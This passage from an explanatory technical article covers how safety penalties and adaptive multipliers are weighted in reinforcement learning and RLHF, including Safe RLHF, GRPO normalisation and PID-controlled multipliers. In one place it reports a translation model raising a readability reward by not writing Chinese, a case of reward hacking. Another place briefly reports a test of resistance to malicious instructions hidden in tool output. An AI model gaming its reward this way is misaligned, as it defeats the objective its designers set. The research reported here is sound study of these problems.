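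This is decent evidence that an adaptive multiplier beats a coarse search over fixed weights. It is weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, because the grid has no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The two methods also differ in more than the weight. The adaptive version divides the whole objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. Multiplying out the formulas shows that the two objectives are identical at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 100 the adaptive version's KL penalty is about 50 times as strong as the fixed version's. The chatbots trained with very large fixed weights were therefore also much freer to drift from the reference model, which may account for some of their poor results. At a weight of 0.01, the fixed version's KL penalty is about twice as strong as the adaptive version's.

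The experiment also does not test what happens when rewards grow, because it compares fixed and adaptive weights within one round, with one reward model. Testing this would require keeping one fixed weight through all three rounds, training a new reward model for each, and checking whether harmful answers became more common as the helpfulness gaps widened.

Wachi and colleagues object that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers, and that training a policy and a multiplier together is complicated and unstable. They instead train the chatbot for helpfulness first and then for safety, using the helpful chatbot as the second stage's reference model and β / λ as its KL weight. In theory the order makes no difference, because exp((r + λg) / β) equals exp(r / β) times exp(λg / β), where r is the helpfulness score and g the safety score. They report better results than Safe RLHF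 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, again starting from Alpaca-7B. But someone still has to choose λ, and if the first stage inclines the chatbot more strongly towards risky answers, the second stage needs a larger λ to undo it.

### Holding a score at the point where it stops helping

The helpfulness score can also rise without any gain in helpfulness, because of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The weight on harmlessness then has to be large enough to offset score increases that only partly reflect real gains in helpfulness.

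In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed to stop increasing each score at the point where it no longer tracks quality, which they call its proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of six other measures of wording and variety as their measure of true quality.

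When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. To find the best combination, they recorded both scores and the quality measure throughout these runs, fitted a smooth surface to the data and took its highest point. That point was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the separate peaks for each score because the two scores are correlated, so raising one also moves the other.

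The best version of the method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both scores to be at their proxy points. Each score has a multiplier between −1 and 1, and the weight on staying close to GPT-2 is 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. If both scores are far too low, both multipliers approach 1, and training concentrates entirely on raising the scores. If a score overshoots, its multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down, which an ordinary positive weight never does, however small it is.

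This version and a similar one, which only required the scores to be at least as high as their proxy points, ended with better quality than fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues allowed ten preliminary runs to tune the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. Targets set 10 per cent too low or too high gave worse results. A third version, which maximised the combined score while keeping each part below its proxy point, did less well, probably because its multipliers oscillated.

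The most relevant result comes from training three times as long as the 128,000 steps for which the fixed weights were tuned. Quality held up better with the adaptive multipliers than with the fixed weights. This supports the paper's argument that the best fixed weighting depends on how long training will last. The support is more direct than most of the evidence from robots because the experiment tests the same weights beyond the training length for which they were chosen.

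Still, neither score measures safety, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality measure because it would fall when either score rose too far. The experiment therefore shows how the method handles over-optimisation, not how often over-optimisation occurs. The method also requires some measure of true quality, which for a real chatbot means regular human ratings. To make the method less expensive, they tried a search that adjusts the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps. It performed well, but they caution that it involved only two scores and a fairly small range of workable targets.

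A ceiling on helpfulness limits what a chatbot can gain by being harmful, much as a cap on the speed reward did for a legged robot. The protection is only partial because the ceiling applies to the average. A harmful answer with a very high score can still increase the chatbot's reward if lower scores on other answers keep the average under the ceiling.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, re-implemented the best version with a learned reward model in place of the two simple scores. The original bounds each multiplier with the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. A given adjustment moves a multiplier at 0.9 only 19 per cent as far as it would at 0, and at 0.99 only 2 per cent as far. With large batches and therefore few updates, the multipliers stayed high for too long after the score had reached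 its target, so the researchers had to replace tanh with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1. Even with this change, the method had the most unstable response lengths of those they compared.

Their own method addresses the cause of the inflated scores. They found that a reward model ranked answers correctly 75.9 per cent of the time when the answers contained only words likely to appear in its training data in that context, but only 58.1 per cent of the time otherwise. They therefore assign a very low value to any continuation that the training data do not support. In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 50.8 per cent of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8 per cent after 158, although its reward kept rising. With the new method, the figures were 57.5 and 61.5 per cent. This helps to keep a reward model's mistakes from overwhelming a safety weight, but it does not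 address harmful answers that are helpful and well supported by the training data.

### Weights that follow the pace of learning

Several recent methods change reward weights during training to speed up learning. They are easy to mistake for a fix for safety penalties that stop working, but their results provide little evidence about safety.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with separate rewards for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. One of their methods multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. They compared this method with fixed weights under three training algorithms and three sets of priorities. It did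 better on all three rewards in four of the nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. In the best case for accuracy, it raised the share of correct answers from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent and cut the average length from 701 to 619 tokens.

That best case is hard to interpret because it used GRPO, which divides by the spread of each group's rewards and so cancels any factor that multiplies them all. Unless Lu and colleagues altered that step, the improvement is probably mostly chance. The factor also leaves the ratio between the three weights unchanged, so if one of them were a safety penalty, the factor would not change which trade-offs increase the total reward. Their second method does shift weight between the rewards, based on how much each one's gradient contributes to overall improvement.

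He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, also shift weight between rewards. They weight each reward in proportion to its standard deviation in a batch divided by its mean. A reward that has become nearly the same for every answer provides little further training signal, so its weight falls. In their example, a model learning to call software tools mastered correctness within about 30 steps, while its formatting was still improving. On a standard tool-calling test, the method raised accuracy under GRPO from 32.55 to 33.53 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 36.27 to 36.35 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one.

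This rule could do harm if applied to safety without modification. Suppose safe answers earn 1 and unsafe ones 0, and the standard deviation of the helpfulness reward is half its mean.

| Share of safe answers | Ratio for safety | Safety's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 22% |
| 99.8% | 0.04 | 8% |

The weight on safety falls as unsafe answers become rarer, even if they are still too common. An adaptive multiplier also falls as a model becomes safer, but only once the safety cost is below a stated limit. He et al. let designers multiply each weight by a fixed priority. This would raise safety's share at every stage, but designers would again have to choose a number in advance.

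### Safety training with images

Ji and colleagues extended Safe RLHF to chatbots that accept images, and again compared fixed and adaptive weights. Across three chatbots, they report average gains of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. A gain of this size would be equivalent to raising the win rate against the original chatbot from 50 per cent, the rate for two equal chatbots, to 67 per cent. For one chatbot, LLaVA-1.5, training on safety preferences alone won 95.7 per cent of safety comparisons on the project's own test set, against 57.9 per cent for the adaptive method. The adaptive method's advantage is that it also improved helpfulness.

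With a fixed weight, the results for a second chatbot, Qwen2-VL-7B, depended heavily on the weight's value. Only a narrow range gave both good helpfulness and good safety, and extreme values led to illogical answers or gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, both win rates ended near 70 per cent whatever its starting value. Like some of the earlier comparisons, this one was not quite even, because only the adaptive method can correct a bad initial value during training, but that ability is the practical argument for adapting the weight.

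The adaptive version also needed a hand-set number, an upper cap on the multiplier, because training without it could make the chatbot collapse. The multiplier reached the cap early in training and stayed there while unsafe answers became less common, so the cap was in effect a fixed penalty weight when the chatbot was least safe. The multiplier then oscillated and finally fell to zero.

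## Normalising several rewards without changing their weights

Much of the trouble with weights on helpfulness and harm comes from learned scores that change scale. An obvious remedy is to normalise a signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, so that a reward whose scores have tripled has no more influence on learning than before. Whether this protects a safety penalty depends on what the algorithm normalises. If it divides the sum of reward and penalty by a single number, a penalty that was too small relative to the reward stays too small. Dividing each by its own spread changes their relative weight from the one the designer chose.

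### Rescaling predictions but not rewards

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early method that avoids this choice by normalising only what a network has to predict. Its experiments used Atari games, where the standard agent at the time, DQN, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping let the same training settings work for many games, but it changed the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost counted the same as eating a pellet, although ghosts are worth far more points.

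Pop-Art, which replaces reward clipping, keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the returns that the network learns to predict, and trains the network on (return − μ) / σ. μ and σ change as the policy improves and returns grow. Each time, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its prediction in the original units stays exactly the same. Across 57 games, typical gradient sizes varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping or Pop-Art, and by a factor of less than a hundred with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the agent trained with clipping on 32 games, and it learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

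An engineer could use Pop-Art in the same way for separate predictions of return and cost. Pop-Art converts the predictions back to their original units before the penalty weight applies, so a collision still carries the penalty the designer chose. Pop-Art makes learning more stable, but because it leaves the penalty unchanged, it can't correct a weight that has become too small.

### Adding the rewards and then standardising

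GRPO normalises the rewards themselves. The usual practice is to add the weighted terms for each answer and then standardise the sums within each group of answers. With S = R − w × C, where R is now one answer's reward and C its cost, the advantage is

(S − group mean of S) / σ_S

where σ_S is the spread (standard deviation) of S in the group. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, this division acts as an adaptive step size. The same holds for a sum. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number changes how far the model moves but not which answers it favours.

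Multiplying every reward by 5 therefore still has the same effect as dividing w by 5. But the advantages keep a spread of 1, so you can't tell from their size that the penalty's effective weight has fallen by four fifths.

To see how much each term contributes, let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and the cost after each has had its own group mean subtracted and been divided by its own spread, σ_R or σ_C. The advantage is then

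(σ_R / σ_S) × Z_R − (w × σ_C / σ_S) × Z_C

The factor in front of Z_C is the effective weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the nominal weight times the component's spread, divided by the spread of the sum.

Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 2, and the cost, with a nominal weight of 1, is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If a share p of answers is unsafe, the cost has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). At a violation rate of 50 per cent, this is 0.5, so the cost has a quarter of the reward's influence on the advantages. At 1 per cent, it is about 0.1, so the cost has only about a twentieth of the reward's influence.

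Each unsafe answer still loses exactly one point of reward, so the penalty itself has not weakened. It has less influence only because fewer answers incur it, as in the original objective.

### Standardising each component and then adding

The alternative is to use Z_R − w × Z_C as the advantage, which keeps the penalty's influence at w times the reward's, whatever their spreads. It also changes how much reward offsets a violation. A point of reward adds 1 / σ_R to the advantage and a violation subtracts w / σ_C, so offsetting one violation takes w × σ_R / σ_C points of reward.

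| Violation rate | Influence of cost, adding first | Price of a violation, adding first | Influence of cost, standardising first | Price of a violation, standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 point | 1 | 4 points |
| 10% | 0.15 | 1 point | 1 | 7 points |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1 point | 1 | 20 points |

If every task reward grows fivefold, σ_R does too, and so does the effective penalty for a violation, measured in unscaled task reward. In this sense, standardising each component solves the problem of growing rewards. But the effective penalty also rises when violations become rarer and falls when the rewards in a group become more alike, even though nobody has decided that violations should matter more or less.

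In practice, groups are too small to show a violation rate of 1 per cent. With 16 answers to a prompt, 85 per cent of groups would contain no violation, and the penalty then gives no signal. (The same is true when the rewards are added before normalising, and in a group where every answer is unsafe.) In a group with one violation, the penalty is 8 points, so a single answer strongly affects the update on very little evidence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. It shows that the noise in an update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards.

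*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, addresses the same problem in groups with only one correct answer by dividing by the spread across the whole batch instead. This works if most groups have a more even mix of correct and incorrect answers than those groups do. For a rare violation it would make the problem worse, because the batch spread at a violation rate of 1 per cent is 0.1, less than half the spread in a group with one violation.

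Standardising each component also discards how much reward a violation gains. The robot in the earlier example earns 10 points by driving carefully and 14 by driving fast with 2 collisions. If a group of days contains only these two behaviours, reward and collisions rise and fall together, so Z_R and Z_C are identical and the advantage is (1 − w) × Z_R. At a weight of 0.9, training favours fast driving even if it earns only a hundredth of a point more than careful driving, while at 1.1 training discourages it even if it earns a thousand points more.

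More generally, suppose each answer's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage. Violations then become rarer if their advantages are below average. If reward and cost are combined before standardising, w must exceed the average reward of unsafe answers minus that of safe ones, which is the marginal trade-off. If each is standardised first, w must exceed only the correlation between reward and cost, which is never more than 1. A weight above 1 therefore keeps making violations rarer in every mixed group, however large the gains from unsafe behaviour become, though it may sacrifice a lot of reward.

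### Constrained GRPO

The order of adding and standardising matters even more if the weights change during training. Girgis and colleagues combine GRPO with adaptive multipliers, scaled so that the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1. They prove that if the reward and costs are added before standardising, changing one multiplier also changes the shared divisor, by an amount that depends on how that cost varies with the total. This rescales the reward and every other cost. Standardising each one first removes this coupling, so changing one weight affects the others only because they must all add up to 1.

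Within a single group, a shared divisor can't change the balance between two components, because it divides both. The balance shifts when training averages over groups with different divisors. In the extreme case, only one component varies within a group. If all the answers earn the same reward and differ only in cost, the divisor σ_S equals w × σ_C, so w cancels and the cost alone determines the update, which is the same whether w is 10 or 0.01. In a group without violations, the cost doesn't vary, so the reward alone determines the update, however small its weight.

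This probably explains much of what Girgis and colleagues observed. In their first test, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. Lava covers 20 per cent of the tiles, and the agent's battery runs down unless it stops to recharge. The limits allowed violation rates of 1 per cent each for stepping on lava and having a low battery. Over 512,000 episodes, adding first drove both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards their limits and gave more consistent results across five random seeds. With fixed weights, adding first brought lava visits close to their minimum at a weight of just 0.01. Standardising first gave more gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often.

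The second test trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path and required 99 per cent compliance on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The third used school mathematics problems, rewarded short answers and set limits on wrong answers and bad formatting.

| Result | Adding first | Standardising first |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 |
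| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Staying on the drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In the driving runs that added the terms before standardising them, the multiplier for the drivable area approached its maximum of 1 and the reward's weight approached zero. The car still kept making more progress along its route, which only the reward encouraged, and compliance stayed below the limit. In the runs that standardised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

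Standardising first did well in these results, but it didn't meet every limit on test data. Compliance on the drivable area was 6 points short, and all three mathematics models missed their targets for correct answers (75, 90 and 95 per cent) after meeting them in training. PPO with adaptive multipliers and a value model doesn't use GRPO's group normalisation. It did better than standardising first on synthetic driving scenes (0.536) and about equally well with the largest mathematics model (89.1 per cent).

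Girgis and colleagues also state that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective, which uses unnormalised rewards and costs. The limits keep their meaning because the multipliers respond to the raw violation rate, but the multipliers no longer show how many points of reward a violation is equivalent to.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Tests without adaptive multipliers support standardising each reward before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are added first, the advantage correlates most strongly with the reward that has the largest spread. For two unrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward first makes both correlations 0.71.

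In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. After training, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were in another language, up from 14.7 per cent before. With MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward before combining them, the share was 5.6 per cent. But adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced the share under ordinary GRPO to 1.2 per cent, so most of the failure came from the original rewards not penalising other languages.

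A further test by Ichihara and colleagues suggests that standardising within each group may not be essential. They measured each reward's mean and spread once, on an older set of translations, and kept them fixed. The model again avoided exploiting the readability reward and did only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They caution that these statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable. They also warn that MO-GRPO's equal weights can be a problem when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style.

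Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to adding rewards before normalising them because different totals can then produce the same advantages. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, for example, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO standardises each reward within the group, adds the results and standardises the sum across the batch. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy, averaged over five runs, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Correct formatting rose from 76.3 per cent with GRPO to 80.7 per cent with GDPO.

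Even so, the nominal weights gave poor control. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for correct answers and for short ones, cutting the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran too long. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals, and got more predictable control by rewarding shortness only in correct answers. Correlation between the rewards may also be a cause. By the correlation rule, if shortness and correctness had a correlation of −0.3, for example, every weight above 0.3 would push towards shorter answers.

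Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *DVAO* and found that neither was consistently better. They trained models with rewards for accuracy and for either short answers or correct formatting. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model size | Adding first | Standardising first | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 39.0 | 38.8 | 13.4 | 42.2 |
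| Mathematics, 8 billion | 46.3 | 45.4 | 14.7 | 47.5 |
| Tool use, 3 billion | 51.0 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 56.7 |
| Tool use, 7 billion | 58.4 | 44.3 | 60.1 | 63.0 |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GDPO left both mathematics models less accurate than before training, in sharp contrast to Liu and colleagues' results. By Jiang and colleagues' description, GDPO differs from simply standardising each reward before adding them only in its final batch step, so that step or its implementation is the likely cause. But Liu and colleagues found that removing the step sometimes made training fail. The two groups used different models and settings, and the conflict is unresolved.

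DVAO, which did best, multiplies each standardised reward by its own spread. This cancels the earlier division by that spread and restores the raw weights, so within a group DVAO balances the rewards exactly as adding them first would, and only the divisor differs. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weighted sum and changes the divisor, basing it on the correlations between rewards. Its method had a higher average score than GRPO and GDPO on programming tests at all four model sizes. Both results suggest that some of the gains attributed to better balance may come from better step sizes.

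Hu and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that involve security. They gave equal rewards for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. On a separate set of attacks, the success rate against a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 13.5 per cent with GRPO to 6.2 per cent, but in the training environment the rate rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. They did not include GDPO in this test.

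*What Broke & Why* (2026) is more negative about separate normalisation. It summarises four training runs with variants of GDPO, none of which beat its existing method, and concludes that normalising every reward dilutes the signal for correctness. One of the four ran out of memory, so normalisation was not the only problem.

In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still standardise each objective separately, but they give less weight to objectives that are nearly satisfied. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics. Applied to a safety penalty, the method would reverse the earlier amplification. At its basic setting, and ignoring any reduction in the reward's weight, the penalty for a violation in the example would fall from 2 points at a violation rate of 50 per cent to 0.2 points at 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge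 that their method does not require training to preserve an objective it has already improved.

### The order of steps

For a designer who can say how many points of reward a violation should cost, the following order keeps that price fixed:

1. Record the raw reward and raw cost of every answer.
2. Update any adaptive multiplier from the raw violation rate. A standardised cost averages zero in every group, so it can never show that a policy has exceeded its limit.
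3. Divide the reward by a spread measured once on a fixed set of answers. Leave a yes-or-no cost as 0 or 1.
4. Apply the weights, add the terms and subtract the group's mean.
5. Divide the total by one number for the whole batch, so that a weight still counts in groups where only one term varies.

When the reward model changes, the engineer repeats the third step on the same answers. Like rescaling the weight, this corrects only a uniform change of scale. None of the experiments above tests this exact order of steps with a safety cost. The nearest evidence is Ichihara and colleagues' test with fixed statistics and the batch-wide divisor in *TRiMS*.

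A designer who can't say how much task reward a violation should offset may prefer to standardise each component, or to scale the terms by the size of their gradients, as Stooke and colleagues did. When standardising, it is sensible to set a minimum for the safety penalty's spread. With a minimum of 0.25, a reward spread of 2 and a weight of 1, a violation never offsets more than 8 points of task reward, however rare violations become.

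In either case, the log should include each term's spread within groups and across the batch, the correlation between the task reward and the safety penalty, and the number of reward points a violation currently takes away. It should also record how many groups contain no violations and how many contain only violations, since the penalty provides no training signal in either kind. When every answer in a group is unsafe, raising the penalty weight doesn't help, so the engineer needs larger groups or some safe answers to the same prompts for the model to learn from.

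## Replacing the fixed weight with an adaptive multiplier

Normalisation can keep a penalty in proportion to the reward, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to keep collisions within a limit. With an adaptive multiplier, the designer sets the limit, and the training algorithm measures collisions and adjusts the penalty weight to try to meet it. It keeps adjusting the weight when the rewards change.

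### The update, step by step

1. Choose a cost that measures the unsafe behaviour, and a limit d on its average.
2. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
3. Subtract the limit from the estimate to get the excess, which is negative if the policy has room to spare.
4. Add α times the excess to the multiplier λ, where α is a step size. This raises λ when cost is too high and lowers it when there is room.
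5. If λ has become negative, set it to zero, because a negative multiplier would reward collisions.
6. Update the policy to increase return − λ × cost, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, the multiplier follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d))

The two-policy robot earns 10 points a day by driving carefully, with no collisions, or 14 by driving fast, with 2 collisions. Suppose the limit is 0.5 collisions a day, α is 0.1, and the robot switches at once to whichever policy scores better after the penalty. While λ is below 2, the robot drives fast, the excess is 1.5 and λ rises by 0.15 per update. When λ is above 2, the robot drives carefully, the excess is −0.5 and λ falls by 0.05 per update. The multiplier therefore hovers around the marginal trade-off of 2 points per collision, with about three careful updates for each fast one. On average, the robot has 0.5 collisions and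 earns 11 points a day.

The same reasoning applies when cost can vary smoothly. Unless λ is zero, it stops changing only when cost equals the limit. If the policy is also the best one for that λ, a small increase in cost must raise return by λ points per unit of cost. If return rose by more than that, a policy with slightly higher cost would have a higher penalized return, and if it rose by less, a policy with slightly lower cost would.

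### Zero duality gap

This search can succeed only if some multiplier makes the best permitted policy optimal. In the cosine example no weight did. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that reinforcement learning avoids this problem under three assumptions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, some policy must meet the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the policy must be free to choose any probabilities for its actions. The highest return within the limit then equals

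the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over policies of R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The theorem shows that the duality gap, the difference between the two quantities, is zero. For the robot, the inner maximum is the larger of 10 + 0.5λ, for careful driving, and 14 − 1.5λ, for fast driving. Both equal 11 at λ = 2. Driving fast on a quarter of days also gives a return of 11, the highest the robot can achieve within the limit.

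The proof relies on being able to mix any two policies, in any proportion, into a third whose return and cost are both weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable return therefore can't rise at an increasing rate as the cost limit loosens. That kind of rise is why every weight failed in the cosine example.

A neural network can't represent every policy. If it can match any policy to within an error ε, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε, so a flexible network loses little. But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only the mean of an action and sometimes its spread. Such a network can't randomize between slow and fast driving, because a bell curve centred between the two speeds would mostly produce medium speeds.

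The theorem also does not establish whether training finds the best policy for each λ. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap vanished when they solved for the best policy before each change of λ. It shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step each time, as in ordinary practice.

Even with the right multiplier, training may not settle on the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that divides its time between regions. At the best multipliers, all of its possible behaviours score equally well, so training keeps switching between policies that are each wrong and meets the requirements only on average. An engineer who stops at an arbitrary update gets one of these wrong policies. The policy also switched late. In one run the multiplier passed the point where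 the behaviour should change at about update 382,000, but the policy took until about update 390,000 to relearn it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by training one policy that takes the multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier after training. A robot built this way would keep a running count of its excess collisions and drive carefully whenever the count was high.

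### How late the multiplier arrives

Suppose the warehouse multiplies all rewards by five, so careful driving earns 50 points and fast driving earns 70. The trade-off is now 10, but the multiplier λ is still near 2, so the robot starts driving fast every day. With an excess of 1.5 collisions per day, λ rises by 0.15 per update. It needs to rise by 8, so the robot breaks the limit for about 54 updates, with four times the permitted collisions. If each update uses 100 days of driving, that makes 10,800 collisions where the limit allows 2,700. With a fixed weight of 3, the robot would never return to the limit, but recovery with the adaptive multiplier is still slow.

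Every update adds α times the excess to λ, so over any stretch of training the excesses add up to the rise in λ divided by α, or to less if λ hits zero on the way. Here that is 8 / 0.1, or 80 collisions a day summed over the updates. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of past shortfalls because it accumulates them in this way.

The identity also applies when the robot improves gradually. If the trade-off grows by 0.01 per update, λ can keep pace only if the excess averages 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. The robot then averages 0.6 collisions a day instead of 0.5 for as long as it keeps improving. This excess is proportional to the growth rate, and a larger α reduces it.

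λ can take even longer to fall than to rise. Cost can't go below zero, so λ falls by at most α × d per update, which is 0.05 here. If the warehouse restores the old rewards, λ takes at least 160 updates to fall from 10 back to 2, and the robot drives more cautiously than necessary throughout. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, where the probability of staying safe must be at least 99.9 per cent. Even a perfectly safe policy beats that target by only 0.001, so each update barely lowers a multiplier that has overshot.

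### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues point out that the ordinary update is a form of integral control, because λ is a running total of past errors. Such controllers tend to oscillate. When cost falls back to the limit, λ is at its peak and pushes cost lower still. λ then falls until cost exceeds the limit again. In one of their runs, cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

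Their PID multiplier adds two standard terms:

λ = K_P × excess + K_I × running total of excess + K_D × recent rise in cost

Training sets λ to zero if the sum is negative, and K_I has the same role as α. The proportional term, weighted by K_P, responds immediately. With K_P at 1, an excess of 1.5 adds 1.5 to the multiplier, and the addition disappears when cost returns to the limit, which damps the swings. The derivative term, weighted by K_D, responds to rising cost even before the policy reaches the limit. It is zero when cost falls, so it never discourages decreases. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms and measure the rise over 15 updates.

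Experiments with this method used a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons, with cost limits from 50 to 200. With an integral gain K_I of 0.01 and no other terms, cost oscillated, and adding a proportional gain K_P of 1 damped the oscillations. Raising K_I to 0.1 also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

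The proportional and derivative terms help less when the trade-off rises permanently. Once cost has settled at the limit, both are zero, and the integral term has to supply the whole multiplier. After the fivefold growth, the amounts by which the warehouse robot's cost exceeds the limit at each update must still add up to about 80 if K_I is 0.1. A proportional term can spread this total over more updates, with a smaller excess at each, and it prevents another round of swings, but only a larger K_I reduces the total. The proportional term mainly helps indirectly, because its damping lets an engineer raise K_I with less risk of oscillation.

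Tuning gets harder when a task has several cost limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports that in one such task, only a narrow range of settings, such as a K_I of 0.001, kept costs fairly steady near their limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead estimates the disturbance from the cost signal, so that the multiplier can compensate for it directly.

Stooke and colleagues also divide each policy update by 1 + λ:

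(reward gradient − λ × cost gradient) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 2 the reward gradient gets a weight of 1/3 and the cost gradient 2/3. At λ = 10 the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. The weights always add up to 1, so a large multiplier can't produce a step large enough to wreck the policy. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy scores best, but the robot learns its task more slowly while λ is high. The method also uses separate value models for reward and cost, because a single model of the penalised reward goes out of date whenever λ changes.

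### Making the multiplier independent of the reward scale

Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO, their adaptive method, as invariant to reward scale. This is true of the policy it converges to, but not of how long it takes to converge. In their robot runs, they started λ at 0 with a step size of 0.0000005. If they measured torque as a fraction of its maximum, it could exceed their 25 per cent limit by at most 0.75. λ could then have reached at most 0.375, even if they updated it at every one of the million training steps.

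Stooke and colleagues saw the same problem when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in PointGoal1, a task in which a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards. With a K_I of 0.001 and a K_P of 0.1, the three runs learned differently because multiplying rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing every controller setting by 10. In further runs without the proportional term, they scaled K_I with the rewards, using 0.001 for rewards at a tenth of their size, 0.01 for normal rewards and 0.1 for tenfold rewards, and learning was the same in all three.

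Their remedy multiplies the cost gradient by a factor s:

s = size of reward gradient / size of cost gradient

The effective penalty weight is then λ × s. At the best policy within the limit, the reward and cost parts of the update cancel, so s equals the marginal trade-off and λ settles at 1, whatever the units. This rescaling made the three runs nearly identical. Comparing how far each gradient would move the policy's probabilities also worked, but the runs differed more.

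For the warehouse robot, s is 2 and λ is 1 before the rewards grow. Afterwards, s moves towards 10 independently of λ. Stooke and colleagues smooth s by keeping 90 per cent of its old value at each update. With that smoothing and α still at 0.1, the effective weight passes 10 after 6 updates instead of 54. By then λ has risen to 1.9, so the robot drives too carefully for about 17 updates while λ comes back down.

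The factor s needs a ceiling, because when a batch contains almost no collisions, the measured cost gradient is close to zero and s becomes huge. It also reflects only behaviour that the policy already produces, so it can't account for a high-reward shortcut that the robot hasn't found yet. *SafeDojo* uses a closely related method, standardising the reward and cost advantages separately before applying the multiplier.

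### Choosing the settings

An adaptive multiplier replaces one hand-set number with at least five choices. The most important is the limit, which should come from the safety requirement. Peng and colleagues warn that limiting the average cost can leave roughly a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the limit on any one occasion. If the requirement concerns single days, the cost can be 1 for a bad day and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is the share of bad days. A limit of exactly zero is a problem because the excess is then never negative, so λ can never fall. For a robot that is still improving, it also makes sense to train with a limit slightly below the real one (0.1 below in the example of steady growth).

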